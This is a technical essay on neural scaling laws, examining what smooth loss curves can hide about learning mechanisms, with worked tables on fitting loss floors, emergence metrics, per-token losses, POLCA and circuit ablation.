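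The slope of the loss curve could change with more training text. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for the slope is γ/(2β), where β describes how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For WikiText, the formula would give 1/3 if β fell from 0.94 to about 0.40 while γ stayed the same. The correlations in WikiText follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, which is roughly where the experiment's models stopped benefiting from more context. Researchers could use the statistics of longer passages to predict when the slope will change, then test the prediction with more training text.

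Part of the gap may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues compared their predicted slopes with the total loss, while Liu and Gore first subtracted a fitted constant for the loss floor. The two sets of exponents therefore aren't strictly comparable.

### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

With u = ln x, a power law over a short range is approximately

L ≈ L∞ + C − αC · u + (α²C/2) · u²

The level of the curve determines only L∞ + C, and its slope determines only αC, so a high floor with a steep power law can match both as well as a low floor with a shallow one. Only the curvature distinguishes them, and it is small over a short range. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows that this ambiguity becomes severe when researchers fit several power-law terms to a narrow range of model sizes.

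The two Chinchilla fits illustrate the tradeoff. The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 nats along with the exponent for data. Adding the floor to the data term gives the loss of an unlimited network:

| Training tokens | Original fit (nats) | Refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40 | 1.82 + 0.59 = 2.41 |
| 50 billion | 1.69 + 0.37 = 2.06 | 1.82 + 0.25 = 2.07 |
| 500 billion | 1.69 + 0.19 = 1.88 | 1.82 + 0.11 = 1.93 |

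The total losses predicted by the original fit and the refit differ by at most about 0.04 nats over the range of the training runs. But at 500 billion tokens, more data could lower the loss by up to 0.19 nats under the original fit and 0.11 under the refit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei tested the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs by searching for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as the ones it returned. At a scale 300 times beyond the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the procedure had missed the best fit. But on a synthetic dataset, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of 75.

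The slope may also change within the fitted range, as it did in all the data-scaling experiments by Minniti and colleagues. They conclude that a high R², a common measure of fit, doesn't establish that the exponent is constant.

### What scaling collapse adds

Complete training curves provide more evidence than final losses. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games, each for close to the compute-optimal length. They then rescaled every curve so that its final compute and final reducible loss were both 1.

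The rescaled curves nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, the differences between network sizes were smaller for much of the run than the differences between runs of the same network with different random seeds. This is possible because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels some of the random variation that persists through a run.

At a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from an additive power law. Let the reducible loss be D^(−μ) + N^(−ν). Compute is best spent when μ · D^(−μ) = ν · N^(−ν), so the two terms stay in a fixed ratio r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of the run, the rescaled loss is

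(r · x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and network size has dropped out. If both exponents are 1/3, every network is at 1.5 times its final reducible loss after an eighth of its training. The collapse supports this formula with unusual precision, but any mechanism that gives the formula also gives the collapse.

Aggregate loss curves can still help measure the quantities that theories disagree about. Subtracting the wrong loss floor breaks the collapse of curves from different network sizes onto a single curve, so researchers can use the collapse to check their estimate of the floor. The collapse is also sensitive to the ratio of the two exponents, which determines the power of network size at which training length should grow. For chess, the estimated power was 1.02, and raising it to 1.2 clearly disrupted the collapse.

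In the quantization model, this power is 1 + α. A value of 1.02 would imply α = 0.02, so eight times as many parameters would remove only about 4% of the reducible loss. Equal exponents for parameters and data are a more natural explanation. This result agrees with the Chinchilla refit, although it comes from much smaller networks and a single game.

### How much a smooth curve can hide

Suppose a network learns a mechanism that saves δ nats on a fraction f of tokens and leaves all other predictions unchanged. The aggregate loss then falls by f · δ. If the mechanism saves 2 nats on one token in 100,000, the fall is

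0.00001 · 2 = 0.00002 nats

The probability of the correct answer rises more than sevenfold on the affected tokens. But if the reducible loss is 0.2 nats and the exponent is 1/3, training on 0.03% more data would lower the average loss by as much as this improvement does.

The fits by Videau and colleagues show roughly how large a departure from a smooth curve must be to be noticeable. Their average errors on held-out runs were 0.33% and 0.41%, or about 0.007 and 0.008 nats at a loss of 2 nats. These errors combine variation between training runs with any flaws in the formula, so the variation alone is probably no larger. Even variation a hundred times smaller than these errors would exceed 0.00002 nats.

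With a detection limit of 0.007 nats, a mechanism that saves 2 nats per affected token could appear suddenly on about one token in 300 without causing a visible step in the curve. If it appeared gradually, it could affect more tokens and still go unseen. In the running example, the reducible loss falls by about 0.08 nats when x doubles from 64 to 128. A mechanism learned over that range would account for the entire fall if it saved 2 nats on about 4% of tokens. It couldn't save that much on a larger share unless other predictions got worse.

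A smooth curve therefore rules out the sudden arrival of a general search procedure that greatly improves a large share of predictions. It doesn't rule out a procedure that helps only on rare, difficult problems, however important, or one that replaces existing heuristics without changing the predictions on the test text. In the second case, δ is zero and f could be 1.

Induction heads are an example of a new mechanism that is widely useful. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and increase the probability of whatever followed it. If a name has appeared once in a text, they help the model complete it the next time. Text repeats itself so often that this improves predictions for many tokens. If induction heads reduced the loss by 1 nat on one token in ten, the aggregate loss would fall by 0.1 nats, 5,000 times as much as in the example of the rare mechanism.

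Language models develop induction heads during a short phase early in training, and this leaves a visible bump in the loss curve. Researchers can see it only if they measure loss at closely spaced training steps. The bump may not appear in a plot of final loss against model size, because all the plotted models could have passed through this phase long before training ended.

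## What measurements below the average can settle

An average loss curve discards information about its components, so the natural next step is to measure them separately. Psychologists did this by fitting a curve to each learner instead of the group. With language models, the clearest success comes from a setting without training, in which one fixed model attempts the same problems many times.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

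A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so more attempts at a problem raise the chance that at least one of them is right. Researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate on a set of problems falls as a power of the number of attempts, k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this is puzzling. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is

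(1 − pᵢ)^k

On every single problem, then, the failure rate falls exponentially. The average over problems is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp

where f(p) is the density of single-attempt success rates. When F is small, −ln(1 − F) is about equal to F, so the quantity in the power law is roughly the average failure rate. If f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) for very small p, the integral is about C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), as it was for groups of people with different learning rates.

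If f(p) = (1/3) · p^(−2/3) for all p between 0 and 1, the exponent is 1/3 and the failure rates are as follows.

| Attempts k | Problem with p = 0.1 | Problem with p = 0.01 | Problem with p = 0.001 | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 99.2% | 43% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 53% | 94% | 22% |
| 512 | almost 0 | 0.6% | 60% | 11% |

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent therefore does reflect how common problems that the model almost never solves are.

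They tested the explanation on existing data from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems. They fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, calculated the exponent it implied, and compared this with the exponent from a direct fit to the average. The two agreed closely, but since both came from the same attempts, the agreement mainly confirms that the distribution fitted the data well.

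A more informative case is Llama 3 8B, an exception in similar data on attempts to get around models' safety training. Its curve fell faster than any power law. At least one attempt succeeded on each prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of prompts with almost no chance of success to slow the average's fall.

The problems that determine the exponent are the hardest to measure. A problem with a success rate of 0.0001 will usually have no correct answers after 1,000 attempts. The researchers know how many problems have no correct answers but not their individual success rates, so they have to assume a shape for that part of the distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error was still about a tenth of the error from fitting the average curve directly.

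This case worked because the problem set supplied the units in advance, and each problem could be measured alone by repeating it. The exponential for each problem also follows from the attempts being independent, so it requires no theory of learning. But the analysis doesn't explain how the model produces its success rates. A model might solve a problem on 1% of attempts through a lucky guess among heuristics or through a search that usually goes wrong, and the analysis would be the same. It also doesn't explain why success rates have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that test designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a pattern when it is a clean power law.

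They suggest that the training loss could also be a sum of many functions that fall at different rates, with one power law dominating at large scale. But nobody has a list of these functions for training.

### Loss on individual tokens

The average loss can be split into losses on individual tokens. Michaud and colleagues recorded these for about ten million tokens on seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The losses did not form the two clusters expected under the simplest version of their quantization model, in which a token has one loss before the network learns the relevant skill and another afterwards. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses spread across roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats).

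The loss on some individual tokens dropped abruptly between one model size and the next, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics for these cases. A monogenic token depends on a single quantum, and a polygenic token depends on several, each of which lowers the loss a little when the network learns it.

It is plausible that a gradual curve reflects many quanta, since predicting one word can require grammar, a fact and some sense of the writer's style. But this explanation makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because a sharp curve can then be attributed to one quantum and a gradual curve to several. Any falling curve is therefore compatible with discrete learning, as the aggregate curve was.

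Even the sharp curves are weaker evidence than they look. The seven models increase in size by an average factor of about 2.6 at each step, so a gradual improvement over a doubling of size could look like a jump. There was also only one model of each size, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that some sharp drops might be noise. They proposed training several models of each size with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

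Michaud later looked at several seeds of one model and reported in a January 2026 essay that many of the sharp drops disappeared. A sharp drop in a token's loss in one run is therefore poor evidence that the token depends on a single, suddenly learned skill.

Averaging over seeds can also hide sudden learning, because the average loss falls smoothly when a skill appears abruptly at a size that varies unpredictably between seeds. Suppose the loss on a token is 2 nats without a skill and zero with it, and researchers train ten networks of each size.

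| Network size | Sudden learning: losses of the ten networks | Gradual learning: losses of the ten networks | Mean in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Nine at 2, one at 0 | All near 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Medium | Five at 2, five at 0 | All near 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large | One at 2, nine at 0 | All near 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two cases differ in their ten individual losses but not in their mean. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the first pattern in several settings, including multiple-choice questions and tests of grammar. Performance across seeds fell into two clusters, and the share of seeds in the better cluster increased continuously as networks grew. Depending on the seed, performance on the same task could appear to improve smoothly or jump suddenly. The pattern remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

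*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Capabilities appeared sharply, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task needed. This is better evidence for sudden learning than a sharp loss curve alone, because it links the drop in loss to a change inside the network. But the evidence covers whole tasks, and it does not show how much of the drop in loss on ordinary text happens this way.

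### Hidden breakthroughs

If most tokens depend on several skills, then separating the tokens isn't enough, and researchers have to divide up the loss on each token as well. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for this called POLCA. It starts from the fact that training moves a network through a space with one dimension per parameter. Any such movement is a sum of movements along chosen directions, and each direction accounts for part of the change in a token's loss:

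change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss along direction b) · (distance moved along b)

The method adds a correction for curvature. Summing the contributions over all of training gives each token a curve for each direction. The researchers use the directions in which the loss surface curves most steeply at successive stages of training. They then group tokens whose curves for a given direction have similar shapes, assuming that these tokens depend on the same skill.

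The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. The task involves two kinds of skill, adding the digits in each position and carrying a 1 from the position before. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions fairly well but not the carrying. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is little better than chance, since two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, and that group contained about three quarters of all the carries that the method had assigned to a group.

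The comparison favors POLCA somewhat, because its best group is picked from 50 directions, while the ordinary loss curves allow only one grouping. Even so, 97% is far higher than trying more groupings would produce by chance, and the researchers knew independently which tokens involved a carry. This is among the most convincing evidence for skills hidden in a smooth curve.

The evidence that these skills arrive suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's acceleration is greatest, and call it hidden if this comes after step 1,000, when the average loss has leveled off. By this measure, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gently it bends, so the percentage shows that many groups changed late in training, not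 how abruptly they changed.

The researchers also trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups changed suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly.

The loss attributed to one direction changed in opposite ways for two groups of noun phrases, with the falls generally larger than the rises. One group contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. These changes partly cancel in an average over both groups, as in the two-task example at the start.

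### Do sudden abilities depend on the metric?

Another approach is to measure whole abilities, such as arithmetic or translation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models performed at chance and larger ones did much better. These jumps seemed to show that models learn some abilities suddenly, even though the average loss falls smoothly.

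In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens and a model scores a point only if all five are right. If the loss per token is L, the probability of getting one token right is e^(−L), and the probability of getting all five right is about e^(−5L), treating the tokens as independent. With the exponent and starting loss of the running example, and no floor because arithmetic has only one right answer:

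| Resource x | Loss per token (nats) | One token right | All five right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 512 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly get none right, and the next smallest would get about two right. The ability would seem to appear between x = 8 and x = 64, although the only change in that range is a steady fall in loss.

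Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The researchers also examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, and one model family's jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of the answers it chose.

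This is strong evidence that a jump in a score doesn't imply a jump in the model, but critics dispute how widely this applies. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams. Performance started to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain value, even with two continuous scores, one of them the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions the statistic used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, too low to count as a jump.

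For the question of mechanisms, there is a more basic difficulty. A gradual rise in the probability of the right answer may come from a different mechanism than the one the test is about. Take a multiple-choice question with the options A, B, C and D:

| Model | Probability of each wrong letter | Probability of the right letter | Loss on the right letter (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5.5 |
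| Medium | 20% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Large | 5% | 80% | 0.2 |

The loss falls by 3.9 nats between the small and medium models only because the medium model has learned that a letter should come next. It still can't tell which letter is correct. Only the large model can answer the question, but the continuous score combines both improvements into one falling curve. Something similar could happen with addition problems, where a network that can't yet carry may still get more digits right by learning to add the columns that don't require carrying.

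*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already found that the loss on six tasks improved in models whose accuracy was still close to chance. The ability may have been growing before accuracy rose, or a separate, easier mechanism may have improved first. Changing the metric can't show which happened, because a continuous score is also an average over mechanisms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by tracking several continuous measures at once, including the vocabulary and word length of a model's output, and finds that they change abruptly together. A shared change is unlikely to be an artifact of one score, but these measures describe only the output, so they don't identify what changed inside the network.

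### Why the ambiguity returns one level down

Each of these methods divides the loss into parts, which can be done in many ways. POLCA's division depends on the choice of directions in parameter space. Suppose a training step increases two parameters by 0.01 each, and a token's loss falls by 1 nat per unit increase in either. If the directions are the parameters themselves, each accounts for 0.01 nats of the decrease. If the directions are the two diagonals between them, the diagonal along which both parameters increase accounts for the full 0.02 nats, and the other accounts for none. Both calculations are correct, but we would count two contributions in the first and only one in the second.

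Kangaslahti and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating the addition experiment with other directions.

| Directions | Share of carries in the best group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest curvature | 97% | 35.5% |
| Steepest curvature, with training stages in random order | 86% | 30.4% |
| Random | 90% | 3.1% |

Even random directions separate the carries well, so this grouping is unlikely to be an artifact of the method. But the number of late breakthroughs falls by more than 90% when the directions are random, so that number depends on the choice of directions as well as on the network. The researchers consider the best choice of directions an open question and note that one direction could combine several concepts.

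Grouping also affects the frequencies on which the quantization model depends. Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how a change in the parameters would affect the loss on each. Many groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numerical sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power of about −1.08, given the measured scaling exponent of 0.083, but the measured power was about −1.24.

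Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the two compatible. But an uncertainty of 0.2 gives a range from −1.04 to −1.44, which corresponds to parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both 0.083 and Chinchilla's 0.34. They also had no principled way to choose the number of groups, and they used only tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which contribute very little to the average loss.

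A different choice of units can even remove the power law from the frequencies. Suppose the skill of rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−3/2), and someone merges the skills into broader ones, with rank 1 alone, then ranks 2 and 3, then 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on. Each broad skill soon has about 0.71 times the frequency of the one before, so the frequencies fall exponentially. If each broad skill takes twice as many parameters as the last, the loss exponent for parameters is still 1/2, as it is for the original list. Two researchers could therefore predict the same loss while one describes the network as collecting thousands of narrow rules that take equal numbers of parameters, and the other describes it as extending one ability to levels that each take more parameters than the last.

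Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "mechanism" that would fix the units and remove this freedom. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module but give no test for indivisibility. Addition could be one quantum, two (digit addition and carrying), or a hundred (one fact for each pair of digits). *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed ability survives a change of metric, data subset and prompt, and whether a mechanism underlies it. But it defines a mechanistically emergent capability in terms of a "latent mechanism", so anyone applying the definition still has to decide what counts as one.

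In his January 2026 essay, Michaud doubts that any clean experiment could falsify his hypothesis. He seems to be right about the general idea that networks learn in discrete units. A defender can attribute a gradual curve to a polygenic token, one that depends on several units, and a messy grouping to a poor clustering method. Measurements can still falsify more specific versions, and the refitted Chinchilla data already count against the version in which learning time is inversely proportional to frequency.

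### Changing the data or the network

The measurements discussed so far only observe training or its results. An intervention changes one thing, so researchers can compare the effect with what each mechanism predicts. This can distinguish mechanisms that produce identical curves without the intervention.

The frequencies in the training data are the easiest thing to change. Neumann and Gros cite a study in which researchers trained transformers on chess positions sampled either as often as they occurred in human games, where frequencies follow Zipf's law, or equally often. Equal sampling led to much better results on chess puzzles. This shows that frequency affects what a network learns, but it alone is no evidence for discrete skills, because a smoothly fitted surface also becomes more accurate where it has more data.

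Changing the frequency of one suspected skill would be more revealing. If a network sees the skill eight times as often, the basic quantization model predicts that it will learn the skill in an eighth of the time. If learning time instead scales as frequency to the power of −0.81, as Michaud and colleagues measured on parity tasks, learning would be about 5.4 times as fast. In either case, unrelated skills should hardly be affected.

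Such an experiment could also help determine the units. Suppose researchers train the addition network on more sums with a carry into the tens position, without changing how often sums carry into the hundreds position. The network should learn both kinds of carry earlier if carrying is one general skill, but only the tens carry earlier if it has a separate rule for each position. The result wouldn't depend on a clustering method, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since learning one skill can make a different one easier to learn, as hierarchical sparse parity was designed to allow.

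The timing of an intervention can matter too. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which noisy data or a change of optimizer during a sudden transition significantly reduced a model's later performance. If a model learns carrying in a short period, disturbing training during that period should harm carrying more than the same disturbance at another time. The timing should matter less if the model learns carrying gradually.

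Researchers can also disable a circuit, meaning a group of components in a trained network that carries out one computation, and measure which inputs the loss rises on. Removing a narrow heuristic should raise the loss on a limited class of inputs, while removing a general search procedure should raise it on many unrelated kinds of problem, especially those that require looking several steps ahead.

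Consider again the hypothetical network in which heuristics and search fail independently, each on a share x^(−1/6) of inputs. Its aggregate curve gives no sign that there are two methods, but disabling each in turn would reveal them:

| Network | Unsolved inputs at x = 64 | Unsolved inputs at x = 4,096 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 25% | 6.25% | 1/3 |
| Search disabled | 50% | 25% | 1/6 |
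| Heuristics disabled | 50% | 25% | 1/6 |
| Both disabled | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If a network relied on search alone, disabling search would leave every input unsolved, and disabling the heuristics would change nothing. These interventions therefore distinguish it from a network that uses heuristics but has the same loss at every scale. Repeating them at several network sizes also recovers exponents that can't be determined from the original loss curve.

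These measurements still don't determine how much each method contributes to the solved share. At x = 64, disabling either method alone adds 25 percentage points to the unsolved share, but disabling both adds 75. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects because when one method fails on a problem, the other sometimes solves it.

The experiment also requires knowing which components to disable. If researchers disable only part of the search procedure, the rest may still work, and they will underestimate the procedure's role. If they disable components that other computations also need, they will overestimate that role. Disabling randomly chosen components of the same size gives a baseline for general damage, but it can't show that the chosen components contain the whole procedure and nothing else.
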